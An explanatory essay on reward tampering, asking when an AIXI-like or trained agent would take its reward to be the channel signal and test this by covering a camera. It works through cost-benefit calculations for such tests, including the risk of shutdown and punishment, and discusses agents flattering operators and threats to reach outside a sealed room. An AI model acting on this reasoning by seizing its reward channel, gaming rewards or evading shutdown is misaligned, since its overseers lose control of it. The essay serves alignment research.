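The proof starts with the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives $\pi$, and a few short operations turn $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair, where $c$ is the length of those operations. A similar argument shows that reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the length by at most $c$ bits, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

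Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the language, since in some language the program for the sensible pair is just "0". They therefore restrict the theorem to "$c$-reasonable" languages, in which the operations take at most $c$ bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately, and less formally, that the sensible pair is complex. It has to specify the size of every human bias and why, for example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. People have also looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. They present the conclusion as a conjecture. Their arguments give good reason to think the sensible pair is long,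 but the policy is complicated too, and the sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate it.

The proved step has a close analogue for reward hypotheses. As before, replacing the rewards in the shortest world-state hypothesis with the number from the channel gives a signal hypothesis that fits, so

$$L_s \leq L_w + c,$$

where $c$ is now the cost of the replacement. If finding and reading the channel takes 40 bits and overriding the old reward takes 10, the signal hypothesis is at most 50 bits longer. That is enough for the weak claim if the test is cheap enough to raise the agent's limit to 55 bits. The argument requires a world model that already contains the channel, so it doesn't apply to the agent that only plays chess. It also requires a reasonable language. $N^+$ qualifies, since its signal hypothesis is only 40 bits longer, but the language in which "0" is a complete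 world-state hypothesis does not.

The strong claim also needs a premise analogous to the conjecture, that the intended feature has no short definition even with the world model available. Nobody has proved this for satisfaction in any ordinary programming language. Nobody has found a simple account of human rationality either, which is some evidence for the premise, but the agent has an advantage over Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who sees only behaviour. The agent also receives numbers that normally track satisfaction, so it can rule out the opposite of satisfaction almost immediately, and it can use the reward channel to refer to a feature that nobody knows how to define.

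## What if computation is charged as well as length?

The universal prior doesn't depend on how much time or memory a program uses. A program that runs for a billion years before it outputs a reward has the same weight as an equally long program that runs for a millisecond. A real agent has to run its hypotheses to get predictions, so it has to take both time and memory into account. A prior that penalizes computation could change the odds between the two hypotheses about reward, because following a cable may take a very different amount of computation from working out how satisfied someone is.

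### Charging for time

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one by dividing each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. A program's penalty is $\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)$ bits, so doubling its running time raises the penalty as much as adding one bit of code.

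Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives each program a weight of $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. Length counts double in this version, so the 260-bit gap in the satisfaction example would become 520 bits.

Speed priors still predict well when the data are not too hard to compute. If a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor using $S_{Kt}$ makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Unlike the universal prior, $S_{Kt}$ is computable, but computing it can take doubly exponential time, so it is still an idealisation.

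### What this does to the length gap

The same charge can apply to programs that take an agent's actions as input. Let $T_M$ be the time that a shared world model takes to reproduce the record, and let $T_s$ and $T_w$ be the extra time that the signal rule and the world-state rule take. The gap in favour of the signal hypothesis is then

$$L_w - L_s + \log_2 \frac{T_M + T_w}{T_M + T_s}.$$

The length of the world model cancels, as before, but its running time stays inside the logarithm, where it reduces the effect of any difference in running time between the two rules. Suppose the world model takes a billion operations per step, the signal rule a thousand and the satisfaction rule a million. The satisfaction rule's thousandfold longer running time adds only about 0.001 bits to the gap.

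Computation time matters more if the feature takes much longer to compute than the rest of the world. Suppose the agent receives a reward every second, and the designers want the reward to depend on how satisfied a person would be after a year's reflection. A rule that simulates that year for every reward takes about 30 million times as long as a world model that simulates one second, which adds 25 bits.

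However, a world-state hypothesis can avoid most of this work. It could use the number from the keyboard until someone tampers with it, and only then simulate the year of reflection. The prior penalizes only the steps a program takes on the actual record, so the simulation adds no penalty if the agent has never seen tampering. If the condition about tampering takes 20 bits to write, penalizing computation time can add only about 20 bits to the gap, however long the reflection is.

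The signal hypothesis benefits in the same way. It doesn't have to compute what a camera would show behind a sheet of paper until someone puts a camera there. Even simulating the channel all the time might add few bits. For the agent that only plays chess, a model of the planet might take a trillion times as long to run as a model of the board, but this would add only 40 bits to a gap of 20,030 bits.

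The time penalty can also grow with the record, while the length gap stays fixed. If one program's total running time grows in proportion to the record and another's grows with its square, the difference between their penalties grows by one bit each time the record doubles. Filan and colleagues prove that programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest programs eventually contribute almost nothing to the prior. This could eliminate a reward rule that searches the whole history again at every step, even if the rule is very short.

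A speed prior probably affects the choice of world model more than the choice of reward rule. Every known general method for simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer takes exponential time. If simulating $n$ particles takes $2^n$ steps, the penalty for a million particles is a million bits, about six times Hutter's guess for the length of the laws of physics. An agent with a speed prior would therefore use a rougher model, perhaps one that includes people and keyboards as basic objects. This would remove most of the bits needed to locate a wire among particles, which helps the signal hypothesis, but it could also make satisfaction easier to specify. A rough model might also leave out parts of the channel that the agent never sees.

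### Charging for memory

Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter use a different prior in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. The agent might hypothesise that its reward is the number the operator gives, or that it is the number the computer has stored. Only the second hypothesis gives it a reason to influence the outside world, because someone could alter the computer's memory after the operator leaves.

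Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes. One tape is unlimited, but the machine can move along it only between episodes. During an episode the machine has to do its work on the other tape, which has $\ell$ cells, and it has to output all the rewards for the episode before it can use the unlimited tape again. The prior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

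so each additional cell costs $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits.

If a hypothesis makes the reward depend on events outside the room, it has to predict those events on the limited tape before it can output the reward. A hypothesis in which the reward depends only on events inside the room can leave predicting the outside world until the episode is over. Suppose that predicting what will happen to the stored number takes 1,000 extra cells. With $\beta = 1/2$, the penalty is 1,000 bits, which would easily outweigh a 50-bit advantage in length. This penalty doesn't depend on how much memory the room takes, because the prior penalizes hypotheses in proportion to the number of cells, not to its logarithm, so the cells that both hypotheses need cancel exactly.

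| Prior | Cost of one more bit of code | Cost of doubling the running time | Cost of one more memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 1 bit | None | None |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2 bits | 1 bit | None |
| Memory-penalised prior | Not specified | None | $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits |

Penalising memory use does not always favour the world-state hypothesis. The operator's satisfaction and the number the operator types are both inside the room, so neither requires a model of the world outside it. An agent that took its reward to be the typed number could still flatter or deceive the operator. The prior is meant to eliminate only hypotheses that would give the agent goals outside the room.

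### The assumption and the theorem

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls a hypothesis benign if its reward matches some feature of the world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Its Space Requirements Assumption is that any accurate enough but non-benign hypothesis needs more memory than the true model of the environment. A hypothesis is accurate enough if its predictions for the agent's whole future, given how the agent will actually behave, are within some small $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities.

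The theorem is that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on benign hypotheses approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero. The proof has three steps.

1. With enough data, the agent's most probable hypothesis becomes accurate about what will happen under its own behaviour.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, that hypothesis will very probably end up using no more memory than the true model.
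3. By the assumption, an accurate hypothesis that uses no more memory than the true model has to be benign.

The penalty may have to be severe. Suppose each hypothesis's weight is its Turing machine's weight multiplied by $\beta^\ell$, and the true machine's weight is $w$. For small $\beta$, the hypotheses that use more memory than the true model have a combined weight about $\beta/w times its own. The proof uses the fact that the data will favour this group by a factor of $c$ infinitely often with probability at most $1/c$. This argument therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most one in a thousand only if $\beta$ is below about $w/1000$.

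If the true machine takes 160,000 bits to describe, the proof requires a penalty of about 160,010 bits for each memory cell. The agent would need roughly that much evidence before it replaced a hypothesis with an equally simple one that used one more cell. It would still learn in the limit, but it might use crude models for a very long time. A smaller penalty could also work, but this proof wouldn't guarantee it.

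The agent always acts on its single most probable hypothesis, and a human mentor chooses its actions when it explores, so the weak claim alone would not lead it to tamper.

The evidence for the assumption is limited. The paper finds that programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the assumption covers every accurate hypothesis, including ones that nobody has written. Programs can also reuse memory, so a hypothesis might predict the outside world in cells it had already used for calculations about the room, without needing extra ones.

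The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the journal version, repeats the argument and acknowledges that it is "hand-waving".

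### Is the simplest model of the room a physical model?

Cohen had posted an earlier version of the proposal online in 2019 and asked for objections. That version penalized time instead of memory. Christiano doubted that the computationally simplest model of the room would be a physical model at all. He thought this was plausible but was less optimistic than Cohen.

He and another commenter worried instead about a program that simulates a simpler world in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might work out that their program is competing to predict the room, predict it correctly for a while, and then change their output to influence the agent. Such a program could be short because the beings, not the programmer, would work out how to predict the room.

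Cohen replied that running the beings' method directly would be faster than simulating beings who choose it. The other commenter answered that the direct method might take many more bits to write, since it could include everything the beings had discovered. Christiano added that building only the most heavily used part of the calculation into the program would recover most of the lost speed. A penalty on computation time therefore rules out these programs only if it is large enough to outweigh their advantage in length, and nobody in the discussion could say how large that advantage is.

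Cohen said that his theorem did not rely on the simplest model being physical, although that idea informed his intuition for one of the assumptions. Christiano agreed that the problem disappears in the limit, because a program loses weight whenever it makes a false prediction that the agent can check. But it could still cause trouble any finite number of times before then. Penalizing memory use does not obviously solve this either. The beings could do their research between episodes, when memory use is not penalized, and leave a compact method of prediction on the limited tape.

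Christiano also found a way around the time penalty in the 2019 version. That prior measured a Turing machine's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could print its description, and it penalized the machine's running time but not the time spent printing the description. He supposed that simulating the intended physics took $10^{15}$ steps per episode and that each step multiplied the weight by 0.999. The total penalty would be more than a trillion bits, compared with about 50 bits under $S_{Kt}$ for the same number of steps.

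A short program could avoid the penalty by calculating the answers to the first $N$ episodes in advance and printing a machine that looked them up in a table. The table might be enormous, but the program that printed it would be only a few bits longer than the physics, plus the bits needed to specify $N$. The prior would favour the intended physics only after $N$ exceeded the largest number that a program of about a trillion bits could specify. Cohen accepted the objection and changed the prior to count the machine's states, then replaced that prior with the memory-penalised one. The newer prior penalises such a table because it would take up cells on the limited tape.

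Other objections concerned an assumption that the 2020 version no longer uses. The 2019 proposal assumed that a hypothesis about later changes to the memory would waste time simulating events outside the room that turned out not to happen. One commenter pointed out that simulating what the operator would do after leaving could help predict the operator's decisions inside the room, so the work might not be wasted. Cohen replied that the simulation only had to be slightly less useful than the fastest alternative, but he had not found a way to state this as a general principle. The commenter thought no general principle would hold, because in some imaginable worlds every detail of one possible future appears inside another.

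This objection also partly applies to memory. If the best way to predict an operator is to model what they expect to happen outside, an accurate model of the room already contains a rough model of the outside. A hypothesis about the stored number could use that rough model and might need few extra memory cells. Cohen's reply about time suggests a possible answer, that the operator will not have thought about everything outside that an accurate prediction requires.

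Another commenter imagined a hypothesis that saved computation time by predicting zero reward for any action it was steering the agent away from. Cohen answered that the prior penalized only calculations about actions the agent took, so skipping the others would not reduce the penalty.

Christiano also asked why the special prior was necessary, since hypotheses that make false predictions eventually lose probability anyway. Cohen wanted the agent to reject the dangerous hypothesis before acting on it. This is a good reason to use a prior, but it makes the agent's safety depend on an assumption about programs, and the agent's experience may never test that assumption.

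### Agents and devices

Penalizing computation can also distort a comparison if the penalty applies to only one side. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to explain a system's behaviour. A device description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an agent description specifies the system's goal. For example, describing the move-choosing network in the Go program AlphaGo as a device requires a long list of numbers, but describing it as an agent requires only a short statement of its goal, to win at Go.

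The universal prior limits how much shorter the agent description can be than the device description, because a device description can always include a general planning program and then state the goal. If the planner takes 500 bits and the goal takes 50, the device description needs at most about 550 bits. A speed prior also adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, so if planning takes $2^{200}$ steps, the total rises to about 750 bits.

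The agent description is still 50 bits long, because the method doesn't count the computation needed to work out the best actions for each goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that, as a result, "everything may look like an agent". They suggest giving a goal of length $\ell(u)$ a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, which would count the 50-bit goal as 100 bits. This is a rough correction, because a short goal can require a great deal of planning. Their experiments don't test it, since they use a grid world with only four possible goals and no speed prior. In that grid world, the method classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a coloured balloon as an agent.

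Orseau and colleagues also note that a speed prior greatly weakens the invariance theorem. An interpreter adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but it can also slow the program down. If it squares the running time, a program that took $10^{15}$ steps gets an extra penalty of about 50 bits. The penalty grows with the original running time, so no constant bounds it for all programs. For two reward hypotheses that share a world model and take almost the same time, most of this penalty cancels. It would not cancel if the prior counted the computation the signal hypothesis uses to simulate the camera but ignored the computation the world-state hypothesis uses to determine a person's satisfaction.

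## Can evidence or experiment settle what the prior leaves open?

An agent can usually settle the question by tampering with the reward channel once, but no number of rewards from a working channel will settle it. An agent that starts out favouring the world-state hypothesis will therefore keep favouring it until the channel fails by accident or the agent decides that an experiment is worth running.

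### What a working channel can show

Write $S$ for the signal hypothesis, $W$ for the world-state hypothesis and $D$ for the record so far. If the two share a world model, they give the observations the same probability, so only the rewards can tell them apart. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(W \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(W)} \times \prod_{t} \frac{P(r_t \mid S)}{P(r_t \mid W)},$$

where each probability on the right takes the earlier steps as given. At step $t$, $S$ predicts the number from the channel and $W$ predicts the number on the box. As long as those numbers agree, every factor in the product is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

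In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen adds the condition that nothing surprising has happened yet, but in an untidy laboratory something surprising probably has. For example, a cleaner's ladder might block the camera for a minute, and the software might read "0.9" off a label on the ladder. The agent would then receive a reward that the box never displayed. If the agent can work out from other evidence what the box was displaying, it has the result of the experiment without having run it.

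### What AIXI is sure to learn

AIXI comes with a convergence guarantee, which might seem to promise that it will find the right hypothesis in the end. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from 2016, states the guarantee for any Bayesian agent whose prior gives the true environment some weight. Let $V^\pi_\mu$ be the average future reward that a policy $\pi$ would really earn, and let $V^\pi_\xi$ be the average that the agent expects from it. If the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability 1

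$$V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\mu \to 0.$$

The guarantee requires the agent to follow the same policy $\pi$ that appears in both terms. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses that it does not extend to actions the agent never takes. An agent that never covers the camera will correctly predict its rewards with the camera uncovered, but the theorem allows it to be wrong forever about what would happen if it covered the camera with the sheet of paper.

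According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers once conjectured that AIXI would converge to the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that a Bayesian agent can stop exploring because its current strategy looks good enough and further exploration looks like a waste of reward. The agent then never discovers later changes in the environment.

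*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to this step never coming. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then lower the expected average to 0.455 or less, so the agent stops trying the second action and will not find out if it starts giving rewards at step 200.

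An agent that is sure to eventually find the best behaviour has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will either bring about any given event or lose its regular opportunities to do so, provided the world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. They are concerned with the agent's own destruction, but the event could equally be putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera. A paper marked "1" left there permanently would violate this condition, since it would deliver maximal reward forever. The three such agents they review, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling, try everything even when the condition fails.

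Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's caution reasonable, given what thorough exploration leads to. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never settle the question.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. If the mentor never covered the camera, Mentee would not learn whether reward depends on the state of the world or on the signal. But when Mentee acts for itself, it still maximises expected reward over all its hypotheses, so it could cover the camera itself if it expected to gain more reward than it lost by doing so.

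### When the agent doubts the channel

AIXI takes the number it receives as its goal. A more sceptical agent could pursue a true reward and treat the number it receives as a possibly faulty report. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this case. In a state $s$ of the world with true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

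where the corruption function $C_s$ leaves the reward alone in a normal state and changes it in a corrupt one. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and yields the maximum observed reward.

They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for that environment. By their "no free lunch" theorem, if an agent cannot rule out any reward function or corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

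The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function undoes the reversal, so the observed rewards are identical. The agent therefore behaves identically in both environments. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other. The robot may suspect that its shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with the cake reward being false and the shower reward being real.

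Everitt and colleagues then make the task easier by assuming that some states are known to be safe, at most $q$ of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. Even then, in some environments that meet all these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward and an agent that maximises expected true reward both end up with an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

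The second agent's failure matters more here, because that agent uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward and does not try to maximise them. Nothing in its data marks a state as corrupt. It settles on the observed reward value that seems the best sign of high true reward, and goes wherever it sees that value. This should discourage a designer who hopes that an agent will leave its reward channel alone because it aims at the true reward.

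Letting the agent observe a state's reward from other states can make learning possible again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other reading to check a corrupt one against. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can also receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can observe the reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right.

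In the box example, decoupled feedback would tell the agent, while the camera has a clear view, what its reward would be with a paper in the way. The agent would then have evidence about tampering before any had happened, and the two hypotheses would no longer fit the record equally well. But the agent has to trust most of these reports. Everitt and colleagues point out that without a limit on corruption, it could not tell a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The agent assumes the limit $q$ from the start, and this assumption settles part of what would otherwise be left to the prior.

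When nobody can supply such feedback, they suggest limiting the damage with a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high rewards are again plentiful, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. The agent does not learn which states are corrupt, and the bound is useful only if tampering is a rare way to get a high reward, which might not be true for an agent with many ways to tamper.

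### What a sheet of paper can refute

If the agent holds up a paper marked "1" while the box displays 0.4, it receives a reward of 1, which refutes the world-state hypothesis.

No experiment can refute the signal hypothesis. Refuting it would require the agent to receive a reward different from the number the channel delivered, but that number is the reward. Cohen and colleagues write in their 2022 abstract that "no observation can refute that". This difference between the two hypotheses comes from how the agent receives its reward, so it would exist even if the signal hypothesis were a thousand bits longer.

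Strictly, the agent could refute any hypothesis except the one about the last link in the channel. It could refute "reward is the number in the camera image" by rewriting the software that reads the image, but this would only lead it to a hypothesis about a later link, further from the world.

The experiment also doesn't refute every version of the world-state hypothesis. AIXI discards any program that makes a false prediction, but it keeps programs with a patch that predicts the exception. If the agent holds up the paper at step 10,000, one such program sets the reward to the number on the box except at step 10,000, when it is 1. The patch takes about 20 bits, 13 for the step and 7 to pick out one of 100 possible rewards, so the experiment shifts the odds towards the signal hypothesis by about 20 bits. If the signal hypothesis was 10 bits longer than the world-state hypothesis, odds of 1,024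 to 1 against it become about 1,024 to 1 in favour. If it was 27 bits longer, the odds against it fall from 134 million to 1 to about 128 to 1, and a second sheet with a different number would turn them in its favour.

A sceptical agent that allowed for corrupt readings could instead conclude that its true reward was 0.4 all along and that the paper had corrupted the camera's reading. Similarly, someone who holds a match under a thermometer does not conclude that the room has become hot. The experiment would not refute either hypothesis for this agent, so the asymmetry depends on an agent that counts every number it receives as reward. AIXI does so by definition, and Cohen describes the algorithm in his example as doing so too.

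### When a test is worth its cost

In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so without risking much reward. A short calculation shows how much reward is worth risking on the test.

Let the signal hypothesis be $k$ bits longer than the world-state hypothesis. For all but the smallest gaps, its probability is then about $2^{-k}$. Let a test cost $c$ in lost reward. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent learns how to gain an extra $g$ per step for the $H$ steps it has left. If it is false, the agent gains nothing. The test is worthwhile when

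$$2^{-k} g H > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k < \log_2 \frac{gH}{c}.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the largest gap at which a test makes sense. The weak claim depends on this limit, which the table lists for an agent that could gain 0.1 per step.

| Steps left ($H$) | Cost of the test ($c$) | Largest gap worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | None |
| 100 | 1 | About 3 bits |
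| A billion | 1 | About 27 bits |
| A trillion | 1 | About 37 bits |
| A trillion | 0.001 | About 47 bits |

Cohen's agent has five rewards left and puts the odds against the signal hypothesis at a billion to one, a gap of about 30 bits. Even if tampering raised all five rewards from 0 to 1, the expected gain would be five billionths of a reward. An agent with the same odds and a trillion steps left should expect to gain about 100 rewards from a test that gives up one, so it would run the test even though it considers the signal hypothesis almost certainly false.

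The weak claim is therefore enough if the agent is patient and has an easy test available. Such an agent will still put the paper in front of the camera even if the strong claim is false by 30 bits.

A designer can also use the inequality to work out how much bias would prevent the test. Doubling the horizon raises the limit by only one bit, so a moderately large bias would prevent the test even if the agent's horizon were extremely long. An agent that expected a reward every second for the Sun's remaining five billion years or so would have a limit of about 54 bits for a test that gave up one reward, and 64 bits for a test that gave up a thousandth of one. A bias of 100 bits would deter it from any test that gave up a noticeable amount of reward. The 33 bits from the void-reward button would deter the agent with a billion steps left but not the one with a trillion.

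A bias of any size won't deter an agent from a test that loses no reward, and the agent can wait for such a test. At a gap of 30 bits, delaying the experiment for a year of one-second steps loses about 0.003 of a reward in expectation. If the test would lose a full reward now and almost nothing next year, the agent should wait. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence that an agent's bias is large enough.

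Shortening the horizon works much faster than adding bits. An agent that discounts each successive reward by a further factor of $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps and a limit of about 3 bits. But this helps only while the world-state hypothesis is the more probable one. If the strong claim is true, even a short-sighted agent already expects tampering to be worthwhile.

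### Tests that could get the agent switched off

The inequality treats $c$ as a fixed loss, such as one missed reward, but some tests risk the agent's whole future. Cohen says in the interview that if an agent tampered with its camera but did not take over the world, people would "get in a fuss about that" and turn it off.

Suppose that a test leads to shutdown with probability $s$, and that the agent earns an average reward of $v$ per step if it carries on as before. The expected cost is then $svH$, and the horizon cancels:

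$$2^{-k} g H > s v H \qquad \Longleftrightarrow \qquad k < \log_2 \frac{g}{sv}.$$

Being patient no longer helps the agent, because a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step and could earn 1 by tampering. If the risk of shutdown is one in a thousand, it should test tampering only if the gap in description length is under 7 bits. If the risk is one in a million, the limit is about 17 bits. To justify a test when the gap is 37 bits, the risk would have to be below about one in a trillion.

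Cohen's fourth assumption, that the agent loses little by testing, is therefore stronger than it sounds. Covering a lens with a sheet of paper for one second loses the agent almost no reward, and a brilliant agent could probably make it look like an accident. But if the agent is patient, the test must also be almost perfectly safe, and the agent must know that it is.

The gain is also uncertain, because an agent that has confirmed the signal hypothesis still has to keep people away from the camera. If it thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the expected gain falls by a factor of a thousand and the limit falls by 10 bits. The limit doesn't fall further, because the agent can see the test result before deciding whether to try.

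### If tampering might be punished

A third, hybrid hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box until the agent tampers, and is 0 forever after. It fits the record as well as the other two. It resembles the dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter, since an agent that avoids tampering because of it never collects any evidence against it. Leike and Hutter chose a prior that gives such a threat a high weight. In an ordinary description language, the hybrid takes extra bits to describe, which lowers its prior weight.

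Suppose that it is $j$ bits longer than the plain world-state hypothesis. A test is then worthwhile when

$$2^{-k} g H > c + 2^{-j} v H.$$

If defining tampering takes 20 bits and specifying the penalty takes 5, then $j$ is 25. For the agent that earns 0.9 per step and has a trillion steps left, the threat adds an expected loss of about 27,000 units of reward, far more than the one unit the agent gives up to run the test. The largest gap worth testing falls from 37 bits to about 22, and giving the agent more steps will not raise it.

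The opposite hybrid, in which tampering brings a reward of 1 forever, is about as short. Whether the two cancel depends on how much reward the agent already earns. An agent that earns 0.9 per step could lose 0.9 by tampering but gain only 0.1, so the pair still deters it. The pair gives an agent that earns 0.4 a reason to tamper, because its possible gain of 0.6 is larger than its possible loss of 0.4.

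Designers might try to make the threat credible by carrying it out, but this could backfire. Suppose they catch the agent reaching for a sheet of paper and have the software send 0 for a day while the box displays 0.4. The plain world-state hypothesis predicted 0.4 for that day, so the penalty refutes it. The signal hypothesis survives because the zeros came through the channel. A version of the hybrid with a day-long penalty also survives. If the signal hypothesis was 30 bits longer than the plain world-state hypothesis and this hybrid was 25 bits longer, the signal hypothesis is now only 5 bits longer than its remaining rival. The agent therefore has much better odds for its next experiment, and if the hybrid is true, it loses only one day's reward by trying.

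## Does the argument apply to agents trained by gradient descent?

AIXI has an explicit prior over programs and a formula that selects actions to maximise the numbers it receives. A neural network trained by gradient descent has neither. After each batch of attempts at a task, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input, so that actions that earned high reward become more likely. The description-length argument applies to such a network only if something in it functions as a hypothesis about reward and something in training functions as a preference for short programs.

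The competing hypotheses could be two settings of the network's weights. One would make the network do the task its designers intended, and the other would make it do whatever the grader (the person or program that provides the rewards) will score highly. As long as the grader scores the task correctly, both settings earn the same reward, so the rewards favour neither. The hypotheses could also compete inside a single network, if training has produced one that works out from its observations what earns reward and adjusts its behaviour to match.

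### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, denies that trained networks will generally come to aim at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent that covers the camera with a paper marked "1" makes that choice.

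Turner's reason is that reward can change a network without the network representing reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led to the press, such as recognising and grabbing trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about clearing trash has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

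Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object around, selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. The description-length argument resolves this ambiguity by favoring the shorter explanation. Turner instead considers which computations a network is already running when its early rewards arrive, and he expects those to be about the task.

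In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly from the rewards that followed them, without learning a model of the world for planning. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward channel, but doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. He also grants that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward, since such thinking could help in every task, unlike habits specific to one task.

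Turner has since conceded that his point about timing is weaker for language models, which know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still expects ordinary training not to turn them into reward optimisers. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

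Even a model-free method can produce a network that tracks reward. A commenter in an online discussion of Turner's essay gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If that is the left lever, a network with no input learns to pull it and keeps pulling left after someone swaps the two. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and was trained through many swaps, changes levers after a few failures without further weight changes. It behaves as though it had a hypothesis about where reward comes from, although the algorithm that trained it contains no such hypotheses.

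### Is reward a natural concept for a network?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, does not go as far as Turner, but he expects reward to be a hard goal for a network to learn, because the network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. For example, a network that writes code receives a description of the problem, while the score goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to change the weights. Ngo adds that reward is not a very natural concept, because it has no application outside training and depends on the training algorithm even during training.

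In terms of description length, this objection is that the signal rule is long. In the satisfaction example, the rewards arrived by the same cable as the observations, so the signal rule could reuse code that the world model needed anyway. A network that never receives its rewards cannot shorten the rule this way.

Ngo also argues that a network that wanted reward would behave oddly when people used it without scoring it. It would try above all to get that conversation added to the training data. Another participant in the discussion replied that training would discourage this, because a network that sacrificed reward to get an episode selected would score worse on the episodes that training did use. Training would instead favour acting as if someone were going to score the episode. The signal rule would then be "do what would score well if someone scored this", which is only slightly longer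 than the original rule.

The same participant argued that human scores don't perfectly track whether a task was done, so a network that attends to the scores will get more reward than one that attends only to the task. The scores contain mistakes, as in the careless typist example, but a network need not store a correction for each one. It can keep doing the task properly and lose some reward, and gradient descent then pushes it towards the grader's actual standard.

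Ngo thinks networks will probably acquire other goals first and pursue reward as a means to them. If so, a network could behave during training exactly as the signal hypothesis predicts without valuing reward for its own sake.

### Cohen's reply

When the Hear This Idea interviewers raised Turner's objection with Cohen, he returned to his example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to treat some observation, presumably the score, as evidence about what to aim for in each game, and it can intervene in that observation. Turner's robot doesn't need such evidence because its task never changes.

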